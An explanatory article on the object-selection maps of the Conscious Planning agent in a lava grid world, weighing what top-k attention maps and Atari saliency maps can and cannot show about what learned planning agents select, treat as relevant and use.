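# What maps of object selection show about learned planning agents

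## Planning agents that select objects, and the maps drawn of them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Before acting, some of these agents plan by simulating where their possible actions would lead. A few planning agents simulate only part of the scene. They pick a handful of objects, predict what would happen to those, and fit the result back into the full scene. Researchers draw the picked objects as highlighted patches on a picture of the scene. Whether the patches show what the agent takes into account, as a reader would naturally assume, depends on where the highlighting comes from.

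### A grid with lava

In *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on an eight-by-eight grid that is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. The agent starts at one edge, the goal lies at the opposite edge, and lava fills some of the cells between. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. An episode (one run of the game) ends with a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the goal, or with no reward if it steps into lava. Every episode has a new layout, so memorising one route does not help.

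The state is the situation at a given moment. The agent tries to maximize its total future reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments, so a goal reached on the tenth action is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, at the outset. Q(s, a) is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. Many agents are little more than a neural network that estimates Q for each action and a rule that picks the action with the highest estimate.

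A planning agent also has a model of the environment. Given a state and an action, the model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent can learn this model from the moves it has already made. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that restates the 2021 work, distinguishes two uses of such a model. In background planning, the model supplies extra training examples but is not used when the agent acts. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model just before it acts.

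Suppose the agent faces a lava cell and has free floor to its right. It simulates "forward", and the model predicts that the episode ends with no reward. It simulates "turn right", and the model predicts a state in which the agent faces free floor. From that predicted state it simulates "forward", which puts it one cell further along a safe path. Each simulated transition (a state, an action, and a predicted next state) is one planning step. The search stops after a fixed number of planning steps, five in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. The agent relies on estimates of Q for everything beyond the last simulated state. It then takes the first action of the most promising path, here a right turn, observes the real grid, and can plan again.

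### Selecting objects with attention

Most neural networks compress an observation into a single list of numbers, and it is hard to find the part of that list that represents the lava. Some agents instead split the observation into a set, and each element of the set is called an object. In the grid, each of the 64 cells is an object, including bare floor. In a driving simulator, an object might be one vehicle. Each object is a short vector that records what is there and where it is. The vector has to include the position because a set has no order.

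Few of the 64 objects matter to any one planning step. When the agent steps onto free floor, only two objects change, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. This is a reason to give a planner a selector, which picks the objects a planning step will work on. The Conscious Planning agent of Zhao and colleagues has such a selector.

Selectors of this kind rely on attention, a calculation that lets a network draw on some members of a set more than others. The planner first forms a query, a vector q that depends on the action under consideration. The network also turns every object i into two further vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a key kᵢ, which serves for matching, and a value vᵢ, which carries the content. (This "value" has nothing to do with Q.) The match between query and key is a score,

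sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a key. A function known as softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, so the attention weight αᵢ scales object i's contribution to the output.

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in ordinary "soft" attention every object contributes something. Top-k attention, for which Zhao and colleagues also use the name semi-hard attention, keeps the k largest weights of each query, sets the rest to zero, and divides the remaining ones by their sum. Take four objects, k = 2, the considered action "forward", and some invented scores:

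| Object | Score | Weight before the cut | Weight after the cut and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own cell | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| The lava cell ahead | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| The goal | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0 |
| A floor cell in the corner | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0 |

The two largest weights add up to 0.82, and dividing each by 0.82 gives 0.62 and 0.38. The goal's value vector had a share of 11 per cent and now has none. But the goal's score still affects which objects are selected. If it rose from 0.5 to 1.6, the goal would replace the lava cell, although nothing about the lava had changed. The calculation also always selects k objects, so even if only the agent's own cell mattered, some other object would still come second and get a non-zero weight.

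The selected set consists of all distinct objects to which the selector gives non-zero weight in one planning step. With a single query and k = 2, the set has two members. A selector may run several queries at once, and their picks may overlap. Zhao notes that k queries with k picks each select between k and k² objects, or two to four when k = 2.

A selection map is a picture of the scene with the selected objects highlighted. Each map applies to a single planning step because the query depends on the action being considered. The same grid can produce different maps for "forward" and "turn left", and a search of five planning steps produces five maps, most of which show states that the agent has only simulated.

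### Four sources of maps

Selection maps are related to saliency maps, which are older and more common. A saliency map shades parts of the input by their estimated influence on a network's output. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 32 works that use such maps to explain an agent's choice of action. Of these, 15 derive the maps from attention mechanisms, 10 from disturbing the input and 7 from gradients. Most of the experiments used Atari 2600 video games. The maps can look alike, with bright patches on a game screen, but brightness represents a different quantity in each method.

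Gradient maps came from work on image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of a network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. The map shows the size of that derivative, |∂S/∂I|, using the largest value across the three colour channels. A tiny change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. For a reinforcement-learning agent, Q(s, a) replaces the class score. The method takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network produces the whole map, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. For example, if a network's estimate for "forward" stays at zero whenever lava lies ahead, making the lava cell slightly paler has no effect and the derivative is near zero, even though replacing the lava with floor would change the estimate completely.

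Another approach is to disturb part of the image and run the network again. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small round region of the current frame, which gives the network less exact information about what is there and where. They compared the agent's logits, the raw numbers it converts into action probabilities, with and without the blur. Each point on the map shows half the squared distance between the two sets of logits, ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², where I is the original frame and I′ is the frame blurred around that point. If an agent has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three actions and the blur lowers the 2 to a 1, the value is ½ × 1² = 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so a bright region shows that the blur changed the agent's preferences, but not in which direction. Greydanus and colleagues drew a second map in the same way from the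 agent's estimate of future reward. They used a blur rather than a plain grey patch because a patch adds colours and edges that weren't in the frame.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) located each whole object on the screen by matching it against stored templates, covered it with the background colour, and computed Q for the chosen action again. The map shows w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a) for each object, where sₒ is the scene without that object, and it keeps the sign of w. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the estimate, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. If an agent in the lava grid estimates 0.05 for "forward" with lava ahead and 0.90 once a mask hides the lava, the lava cell gets −0.85, and Iyer and colleagues would call it "bad". The amount of computation grows with the number of objects,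 because Q must be computed again for each one.

Attention weights need no second run, because the network already computes them. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari agent in which all visual information passes through four soft attention mechanisms before reaching the part that chooses the action. They laid the weights over the game frame, so that brightness shows the attention weight at each location. The weights of one mechanism add up to 1 across the frame. The agent uses these weights in its calculation, but each location contributes its weight times its value vector, and the map omits the vector. A large weight on a vector close to zero therefore adds little. The vectors had also passed through layers that mix in neighbouring pixels and earlier frames, so a bright spot may not represent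 the pixels directly beneath it. Mott and colleagues cautioned that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

Selection maps most closely resemble these attention maps, but top-k attention sets most weights to exactly zero, which gives the selection map a sharp boundary. The weights also govern one simulated transition, so a selection map concerns a prediction that the search may later discard, while an attention map of an Atari agent concerns the action it is about to take.

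### Selected, relevant, used

A selection map highlights the objects to which the selector gave a non-zero weight in a planning step. Anyone with access to the network can look up these weights. Readers may also infer that a highlighted object is relevant to the task or that the agent uses it, but the map directly shows only that the planner selected it.

The relevant set contains the objects that matter for a planning step, according to a stated rule that does not depend on the map. Zhao and colleagues count a cell as relevant if it changes during the transition or affects reward or termination. Under that rule, a step onto free floor has two relevant cells, and a turn has one, the agent's own. A step into lava makes the lava cell relevant because it ends the episode. The goal on the far side is in none of these sets, although it is central to the game as a whole. A rule for relevance therefore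 has to specify whether it applies to a single planning step or to the whole game.

Researchers can use the rule to calculate coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of relevant objects that are selected, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. Researchers need to compare both with chance level, the score that a random selection of the same size would get.

An agent uses an object if changing that object, with the rest held fixed, changes what the agent predicts or does. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input, the environment or the network. Mott and colleagues tried this in Seaquest, a game in which the player shoots fish from a submarine. They pasted an extra fish into the image at a moment and place where the game never produces one. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired.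 Since the pasted fish could not die, the agent turned back and fired again. This is a single demonstration in a single game, but it provides evidence about use that a map of an undisturbed frame cannot, because only the fish was changed.

In the lava grid, an object can be selected, relevant or used without being either of the other two. For example, when the action is "turn left" and k = 2, only the agent's own cell is relevant, but the selector must pick a second object, which might be a floor cell in the far corner. If the model has learned to predict turns correctly whatever the second object is, swapping that floor cell for lava changes only the prediction for that corner, and does not affect whether the agent turns. The map then highlights an object that is neither relevant nor, in any interesting sense, used.

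Now suppose the action is "forward", lava is directly ahead, and the selector picks the agent's own cell and the goal. The lava cell is relevant because it determines whether the episode ends, but it isn't selected. Unless another part of the agent makes up for the omission, the model predicts the same safe step whether the cell holds lava or floor, and the agent walks into the lava. In this case the map could alert a reader to the problem, but only if they notice that the lava cell isn't highlighted.

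In the remaining case, an object that is neither relevant nor selected still affects what the agent does, which is harder to see on a map. Suppose that during training a blue floor tile always lay on the side of the grid with the safer path, and the network that estimates Q came to rate states more highly when the agent faces the tile. The tile is not relevant, because it never changes and has no effect on reward or termination, and the selector never picks it. Yet moving it to the other side changes which way the agent turns. An object could bypass the selector in this way in the Conscious Planning agent, because its estimator of Q takes in the whole set of objects.

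Agents do pick up cues of this sort. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top edge of Atari frames that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained networks to predict the expert's moves. Control agents got random values in the same place. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps clearly distinguished the groups by showing that the agents with informative hints depended on pixels that had no role in the game.

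Researchers can easily substitute one of the three statements for another, even when choosing a method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several kinds of saliency map on 50 agents for each version of a custom Pong game. It chooses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, partly because its maps put more of their weight on objects and less on the background. That is a good reason if the agents use the objects, but a method that highlighted the ball and paddles regardless of what the agents used would meet the same criterion.

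Evidence about agents that select objects comes from their design, single pictures, counts and averages over many states, tests that hide objects or change the game, and studies of the activations inside the network. We need to ask whether each kind can support the claim that the agent selected an object, that the object was relevant, or that the agent used it.

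## What a planner's design guarantees about selected and unselected objects

Some facts about a selection map follow from how the agent's parts connect, so they hold regardless of what the agent has learned. The Conscious Planning agent predicts with a transition model that works on the selected set, but it ranks its options with an estimator of Q that works on the whole grid. Its design therefore supports a fairly strong claim about what the agent predicts and a much weaker one about what it does.

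### One planning step, part by part

For each of the 64 cells, the agent receives three integers that encode the cell's contents and their status. An encoder looks up a learned vector for each integer and averages the three vectors into 24 numbers. It then appends 8 numbers for the position, which start out as the cell's coordinates measured from each of the four corners. The result is an object of 32 numbers. In these experiments the encoder processes each cell separately, so at this stage an object carries information only about its own cell. The Atari agent of Mott and colleagues does not have this property.

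Suppose the search is considering "forward". The selector has k learned query vectors and combines each of them with the action. Every query then scores all 64 objects. If T is the set of the k objects with the largest softmax weights for one query, top-k attention replaces each weight αᵢ with

α′ᵢ = αᵢ / Σⱼ∈T αⱼ if object i is in T, and α′ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Each query produces one output vector, Σᵢ α′ᵢvᵢ. The selector therefore passes on k vectors, or slots, and each slot is a blend of k objects.

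A stricter design would either select or reject each object outright. Zhao and colleagues tried this first but abandoned it, because the model had to predict the game well to learn which objects to select, and had to select the right ones fairly often to learn to predict the game. Top-k attention leaves the weights inside T adjustable, so training can improve selection and prediction together.

The selector gets no direct training signal about which objects are relevant. The transition model learns from its errors in predicting the next state, the reward and the end of the episode. Zhao and colleagues added a loss term that penalises the network when it fails to infer the action from the slots before and after the simulation. This raised success rates in unfamiliar layouts, especially with small k. It might also train the selector to keep an object only because that object reveals the action.

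The simulation runs on the slots, which exchange information with one another and receive the action as input. A separate predictor uses the slots before and after the simulation to estimate the reward and whether the episode ends. An integrator then writes the changes back into the full grid. It combines each of the 64 objects with the action to form a query, which retrieves the relevant information from the predicted slots. The integrator doesn't use a softmax, so a weight can be exactly zero and a floor cell in the corner can receive nothing from the slots. It also copies the position numbers unchanged, so a step forward is represented as a change in the content of two cells, the one the agent leaves and the one it enters.

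| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Observed grid | 64 objects |
| Selector | 64 objects, action | k slots |
| Simulator | k slots, action | k predicted slots |
| Reward and ending predictor | Slots before and after simulation, action | Reward, whether the episode ends |
| Integrator | 64 objects, predicted slots, action | 64 predicted objects |
| Value estimator | 64 objects, observed or predicted | Q for each action |

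### What has to pass through the selected set

The integrator has no self-attention (attention among the members of a single set), so one cell can get information from another only through the slots. Zhao concludes that the integrator cannot bypass the selection.

In the example of the step into lava, the predictor of endings gets its information from the slots. If every query gives the lava cell a weight of zero, the cell's content does not enter any slot. As long as the selected set and its weights stay fixed, the model then predicts the same reward, ending and changes elsewhere in the grid whatever the unselected cell contains, which soft attention does not guarantee.

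Zhao's argument is clearest when a change in one cell depends on another cell. A turn depends only on the agent's own cell and the action, and the integrator has both when it forms the query for that cell. The integrator's final linear layer might learn to rotate the agent without using the slots. The absence of self-attention does not rule this out, but whether the layer can do it depends on the layer's details.

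A larger qualification concerns the words "fixed weights". The selector computes its scores from keys, and it matters what goes into a key. Suppose first that each key comes from a single object. An object outside T then has no influence on the weights, as we can see by putting the softmax formula into the top-k formula. The common denominator cancels, which leaves

α′ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ∈T exp(sⱼ).

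In the earlier example, the agent's own cell scored 2.0 and the lava cell 1.5, which gave weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Those weights stay the same whether the goal scores 0.5 or −5. The goal has an effect only if its score rises enough to put it in T, and then it appears on the map.

Suppose that self-attention mixes the 64 objects before the selector computes the keys. Each key then contains information from every cell. Lava in a far corner could change the scores of the two leading cells from 2.0 and 1.5 to 1.5 and 2.0, swapping their weights, or it could push one of them out of T. The corner cell would then affect the prediction even though it stayed dark on the map.

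The published descriptions suggest that the keys are mixed, meaning that each key contains information from all the objects. Zhao warns against applying self-attention to the objects that supply the value vectors, because every value would then be a mixture of all objects and the selection would lose its purpose, but the warning does not mention keys. The thesis also describes the queries as running over a "transformed" version of the state, and the selector diagram in the 2021 paper includes a self-attention layer. In the released code, the file that defines the agent, *DQN_CP.py*, does not show whether the keys are mixed, because it imports the whole transition model, including the code for the keys, from *components_CP.py*. Until someone settles this, it is safest to assume that an unselected object cannot pass its content into the simulation but may influence which objects are selected.

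The guarantee also weakens as the search goes deeper. In the second planning step, the 64 objects are predictions, and each may contain traces of cells that the selector blended into the slots one step earlier. Training pushes each predicted object towards the encoding of a single cell, so these traces should be faint in a well-trained agent. Even so, a highlighted cell in the fourth simulated state indicates that cell's content less reliably than one in the real grid.

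The design guarantees much less about the objects the selector picks than about those it leaves out. Even an object with a large weight has no effect if later layers don't use its part of the slot.

### How large the selected set can get

Each slot selects its own top k objects, so k queries can together select up to k² objects. For eight slots (k = 8), the upper limit is all 64 objects in the grid.

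The selector may also have several heads, which are parallel attention calculations, each with its own learned matrices. Zhao and colleagues call the selection multi-head and report eight heads for the self-attention layers. *DQN_CP.py* also passes a setting for the number of heads to the transition model. The following limits apply if the selector also has eight heads and each makes its own picks.

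| k | Distinct objects, one head | Distinct objects, eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 32 |
| 4 | 4 to 16 | 4 to 64 |
| 8 | 8 to 64 | 8 to 64 |
| 16 | 16 to 64 | 16 to 64 |

The figures for eight heads, and the conclusion that a selector with k = 8 could cover the entire grid, are upper limits inferred from the counting rule. A trained selector may stay far below them, since queries that serve the same prediction may well overlap. But the limits conflict with Zhao's description elsewhere in the thesis, which says that a transition can relate only a few objects, "no more than the size of the bottleneck". The size of the bottleneck does limit the number of slots, but it may not limit the number of objects.

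If the selected set covers the whole grid, there are no unselected objects for the guarantee to apply to. A map drawn from one attention head, like those published in 2021, can show a cell as dark even though another head selected it. To claim that an object's content did not enter a prediction, a researcher has to check the weights of every query in every head.

The design reduces computation in any case, because the reduction depends on the number of slots. Full self-attention among 64 objects compares 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of objects, while attention between 64 objects and eight slots compares 64 × 8 = 512 object-slot pairs.

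### The value estimator's route around the selector

The agent still has to turn its predictions into an action. The search starts with one unexplored branch for each of the three actions. A planning step takes a branch, simulates it and adds three new branches from the predicted state. The estimated worth of a branch is

v = σ + γᵈ Q(ŝ, a),

where σ is the discounted sum of the rewards predicted so far, γ the discount factor, d the number of simulated steps behind the branch and ŝ the state they lead to. When the search stops, the agent compares the open branches and any simulated endings to find the most promising path.

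In the lava grid, only reaching the goal gives a reward. If the predictions are right, σ is therefore zero on every path that does not reach the goal within five steps, and the ranking of the open branches depends only on Q. The value estimator computes Q from all 64 objects, without a selector filtering them first, by passing them through three layers of self-attention and averaging the result. The integrator has carried most of these objects over from the observed grid with little or no change.

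An example with invented numbers shows the effect. After a simulated step forward, the best next action has a Q of 0.80, so that branch has a value of 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.79. After a simulated right turn, the best Q is 0.78 and the branch's value is about 0.77, so the agent steps forward. Now someone adds lava in a distant part of the grid, and the selector does not pick it for either action. The selected sets and the highlighted cells stay the same, but the value estimator lowers the 0.80 to 0.70. The forward branch falls to about 0.69, and the agent turns right because of an object that neither map highlights. That may be the right choice, since the new lava could block the way ahead.

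Zhao chose this arrangement deliberately, because an estimate of long-term reward must account for objects that will matter later, even if they play no part in the current transition. Zhao adds that the value estimator can learn to ignore objects without an explicit selector. It may well do so, but a selection map can't show which objects it ignores.

The released code matches the description. In *DQN_CP.py*, the value estimator receives the encoder's full output, and both versions of the tree search take the value estimator as an input. With planning switched off, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and never calls the selector.

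Even with planning on, some candidate actions never get a map. In unfamiliar layouts Zhao and colleagues have the search pick its next branch at random instead of taking the most promising one. The search chooses among 3 branches at the first planning step, then 5, 7, 9 and 11, as long as no simulated step ends the episode. If all open branches are equally likely, the chance that a given first action goes unsimulated is

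2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × 8/9 × 10/11 ≈ 0.37.

The agent can take a first move that it never simulated. The published pseudocode compares unexplored first moves with simulated ones, so the agent chooses an unexplored move if its Q is high enough. Such a move has no selection map, so a researcher can't use one to explain it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. In June of that year, Mott and colleagues presented attention as a way to directly observe the information their agent uses to choose its actions. Language researchers had already begun to argue about such claims.

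In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. They compared each word's attention weight with gradients and with the effect of leaving the word out, and often found only a weak correlation. They also searched for alternative weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. For a negative film review, very different weights from the trained network's gave almost the same verdict. They argued that if two such different attention maps fit the same output, it is hard to present either as the reason for it.

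In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network learns them together with everything else. They trained complete networks to give similar outputs with different attention and partly succeeded, but the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. They also found that replacing learned attention with uniform weights barely hurt performance on some tasks. Such tasks can't tell us much about whether attention explains anything, because the network hardly needs learned attention to do them. Finally, they questioned Jain and Wallace's standard, since an output can have more than one valid explanation.

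*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021), the later work closest to top-k selection, tested attention that sets many weights to exactly zero. On three text classification tasks, it found only a weak relationship between a word and the internal vector at the same position, because earlier layers had mixed in the rest of the text. A zero weight on the vector therefore did not mean that the word had no influence. Sparsity did not make attention a better guide to the influential words, and may have made it a worse one.

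That objection is much weaker against the Conscious Planning agent's value vectors, because the encoder processes each grid cell separately and Zhao does not apply self-attention to the values. It applies to the keys if they are mixed. It would apply fully to an agent that gets its objects from a convolutional network, where the vectors already cover overlapping patches of pixels.

The argument from alternative weights applies here almost unchanged. In the earlier example of a left turn with k = 2, any of the other 63 cells could fill the second place without harming the prediction, so 63 different selection maps fit the same correct prediction, and the agent produced only one of them. The weak correlation between weight and importance also remains a concern within the selected set, where a larger weight need not mean a larger effect. Exact zeros do rule out the case where an object with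 a tiny weight still affects the simulation because its value vector is large.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests suggest two checks for selectors. Researchers could replace the learned selector with one that picks objects at random, the counterpart of uniform weights, to see how much the planner depends on the learned choice. They could also retrain the agent and see whether it selects the same objects. Zhao and colleagues trained 20 copies of their agents from different random seeds, which would be plenty for the second check, but they used the runs to compare success rates and prediction errors.

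### Does better performance show better selection?

Zhao and colleagues expected the selector to help in unfamiliar layouts. If a prediction doesn't depend on the irrelevant parts of a scene, it shouldn't go wrong when those parts change.

To test this, they trained each agent for 2.5 million moves on grids where it had to cross between the left and right edges and each eligible cell had a 0.35 probability of holding lava. They then froze the network and tested it on grids with the start and goal at the top and bottom edges, at lava probabilities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The version without a selector simulates all 64 objects but otherwise shares as much of the design as possible. According to the project's instructions, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the same command trains both versions, and one switch turns the selector off.

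On the kind of grid they had trained on, both planning agents learned the task, and so did a model-free agent, which has no transition model and acts on Q alone. The three did not differ significantly. The differences appeared in the unfamiliar layouts:

| Comparison | Result in unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|
| Selector (k = 8) or no selector | Higher success with the selector at all four lava levels |
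| k = 2, 4, 8 or 16 | 4 and 8 did best, and every size beat no selector |
| Top-k or soft attention in the selector | Higher success with top-k |
| Planning on or off during the test | Higher success with planning on |
| Planning off during the test, or a model-free agent throughout | Higher success for the agent trained with planning |
| Random or best-first choice of branches | Significantly higher success with random choice |
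| Joint or two-stage training, same selector design | Higher success with joint training |

Each result comes from 20 training runs. The shaded bands in several plots are labelled as standard deviations in the 2021 paper, but as 95 per cent confidence intervals in Zhao's thesis. For 20 runs, such an interval would extend a little under half a standard deviation either side of the mean, so how clear the smaller gaps are depends on which label is correct. But the selector's advantage also held when Zhao and colleagues changed the available moves. When they enlarged the grid, the agent with a selector lost performance more slowly than the agent without one.

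The comparison with soft attention comes closest to showing that leaving objects out helps. A soft selector also compresses the grid into k slots, but each slot contains a little of all 64 objects. Top-k attention did better with both k = 4 and k = 8. The two kinds of selector predicted the next state about equally well on familiar grids, so a general difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the result. It seems reasonable to conclude that giving some objects zero weight helps the agent generalise, though the comparison doesn't show which objects those were.

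Other comparisons show that the agent's success also depends on things besides the selector. An agent trained with planning beats the model-free agent even when it doesn't plan during the test and so never runs its selector. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to better value estimates and a better encoder, which the transition model helps to train. Switching between random and best-first search also changes the success rate, although the selector stays the same. In the two-stage version, the encoder and transition model first learn from random moves, then stay fixed while the value estimator learns. That agent has the same selector design as the standard one but does worse, even with a million extra moves for the first stage. According to the thesis, the likely reason is that its encoder never adapts to the value estimator.

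A test with distracting colours shows why the cause is hard to identify. Zhao and colleagues gave every cell a random colour, chosen from six and redrawn at each observation, and the agent with the selector still did better than the one without. They suggest that the encoder learned to filter out the colours, so the selector could still find the relevant objects. If so, the encoder removes some irrelevant detail before the selector runs, and a selection map would not show this.

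In another game, the agent got half a point for fetching a key and another half for then opening a chest. Stepping up to the chest earns a reward only if the agent already has the key, so Zhao and colleagues reason that the selector should also pick the key when the agent considers that step. The agent with the selector again scored higher than the agents it was compared with. But the published results for this game are total scores, and an agent could score well without ever selecting the key at that point, because the value estimator receives the whole grid as input and could have learned to send the agent to the key first.

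## What single pictures of selection have been taken to show

A selection map shows which objects a selector picks at a single planning step, which success rates do not show. Zhao and colleagues published three selection maps of the Conscious Planning agent in an appendix, and Zhao interpreted them differently in the thesis four years later.

### Three maps, read twice

The maps come from a fully trained agent in unfamiliar layouts. Zhao and colleagues used the version with k = 2 because a small selected set is easier to see. They drew only the selections of the best-performing attention head, which selects two to four cells. Selected cells appear in inverted colours, so the red agent turns teal, orange lava turns blue and the green goal turns pink.

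| Considered action | Highlighted cells mentioned | Reading in 2021 | Reading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Agent's own cell, goal | The agent takes in its own location; the goal is unexplained | Only the agent's own cell matters; attention to the rest is "quite random" |
| Turn right | Agent's own cell, lava on its right, goal | The agent also attends to the lava on its right; the goal is unexplained | As for the left turn |
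| Step forward | Lava cell ahead | The agent considers the cell it faces before stepping | The same, because the agent predicts that this cell will change |

The two works appear to use the same pictures. Both show the actions in the same order, explain that a small k makes the maps clearer, and describe the third map in almost the same words. Both also warn that the pictures "do not serve statistical purposes".

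In 2021, Zhao and colleagues seemed to treat the lava on the right as something the agent had reason to check before turning that way, but of its attention to the goal they wrote that "we cannot interpret such behavior". By 2025, Zhao counted attention to both as random, along with attention to any other cell outside the agent's own, because a turn changes only the agent's cell. The earlier reading makes sense if we ask what matters for crossing the grid, and the later one if we ask what matters for a single simulated transition.

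The later reading fits the design better. Every query must fill both its places, so the selection of lava, which looked like foresight, may just have filled a spare place. But the map would look the same if the selector had learned to check the side the agent turns towards.

The pictures also don't justify the word "random". Suppose the selector filled its spare places with cells drawn evenly from the other 63. If the left turn had one spare place and the right turn had two, the probability of the goal appearing in both maps would be 1/63 × 2/63, or about 1 in 2,000. Even with three spare places in each map, the most that k = 2 allows in one head, it would be only 1 in 441. So the goal may well appear for a reason. This is weak evidence, because someone chose the maps, they may show the same grid, and a reader might have found some other repeated cell just as striking. The goal may be a convenient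 filler because every grid has one, or the part of the model that predicts reward may rely on it, since only reaching the goal earns a reward. If the goal is a filler, removing it from the selected set should leave the predicted reward unchanged.

For the step forward, Zhao added that the agent considers the lava cell because it predicts that the cell will change. This can't be literally true, because no prediction exists when the selector picks a cell; the simulator runs afterwards. More plausibly, training taught the selector to pick cells that a forward step usually changes. But it may instead have learned to pick lava because lava ends the episode, or to pick any lava close to the agent, as the right-turn map might suggest. Forward steps onto bare floor and turns with lava ahead would help separate these explanations, but the three maps include no forward step onto floor.

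### A winning shot in Pong

Researchers often use saliency maps to infer the strategy behind an agent's moves, not just which objects matter. In an influential example, Greydanus and colleagues used their blur maps to examine a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed the ball at the top.

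Greydanus and colleagues changed their minds after making maps of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the winning shot, it highlighted only the ball. They reasoned that the movements of the ball and the opponent are fully predictable, so the agent hardly needs to watch them and can win by executing "a precise series of actions". They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted, meaning it had learned moves suited only to this one opponent, and argued that nobody could have learned this from watching it play.

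The maps showed that blurring the ball in the current frame barely changed the agent's preferences, which watching it play would not reveal. They also suggested an explanation that the researchers had not considered, but another is possible. The blur affects only the current frame, and the agent has a memory of earlier frames, so it might follow the ball closely with the help of that memory and still be insensitive to one blurred frame.

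A preliminary experiment by Greydanus and colleagues fits the rival explanation. When they shrank the agent's memory vector by 1 per cent, the effect on its preferences was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They noted that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Their explanation of the second map is also rather flexible. They said the paddles no longer matter after the winning shot because neither can change the outcome. In that case the ball should not matter to the agent's choice of action either, although it could still affect the estimate of future reward. If determinism explains a dark ball and a settled outcome explains a bright one, it's hard to see which map would have counted against the account. A better test would be to nudge the ball off course and see whether the agent still makes the same moves.

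### Forty explanations and three tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how often researchers test such readings. They searched papers that cite the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map. Of 90 papers, 11 used maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further test |
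|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur or similar disturbance | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Covering whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, bright regions are taken to show what the agent focuses on. Four of the claims are about the Pong agent, and none of these four comes with a test.

The three tested claims held up. Pictures suggested that an agent playing Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and further games showed that it mostly died of suffocation. Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to a familiar path, and the agent went past it. The third claim concerned a Space Invaders agent that tended to shoot from the far left. When the researchers turned the enemy formation upside down, it kept shooting from the left and failed to clear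 the ships. Researchers offered the other 37 explanations without further tests, which does not mean the explanations are wrong. However, Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments, which cast doubt on several popular readings.

Atrey and colleagues describe three pitfalls in these papers. One is subjectivity, because no saliency method defines a concept such as "aiming" and the viewer has to supply it. In Space Invaders, for instance, Greydanus and colleagues found that the area above the agent's ship was often bright on the saliency map. They suggested that this might help the agent judge whether it was safe from enemy fire or whether it had a clear shot, and the map is consistent with both purposes.

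Another pitfall is making unfalsifiable claims. A 2016 paper reported that an agent playing Seaquest noticed a diver, whom the player is supposed to rescue, but "misunderstood [the diver] as an enemy" and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood. A researcher can check whether the agent fires at divers. To test the misunderstanding too, the researcher could predict that the agent fires about as often at a diver as at an enemy in the same position.

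The last pitfall is cognitive bias. People learn a game by sorting what they see into kinds of object and working out how they affect each other, and they readily assume that a network has done the same. They then take a bright patch on the ball to mean that the network has a concept of a ball. The survey includes a claim about Enduro, a racing game in which the player must overtake a set number of cars. When 13 cars remained, the bright region moved from the road to the counter, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Readers may similarly take the lava in the right-turn map to mean that the agent checks for lava before turning, as a careful driver checks the road.

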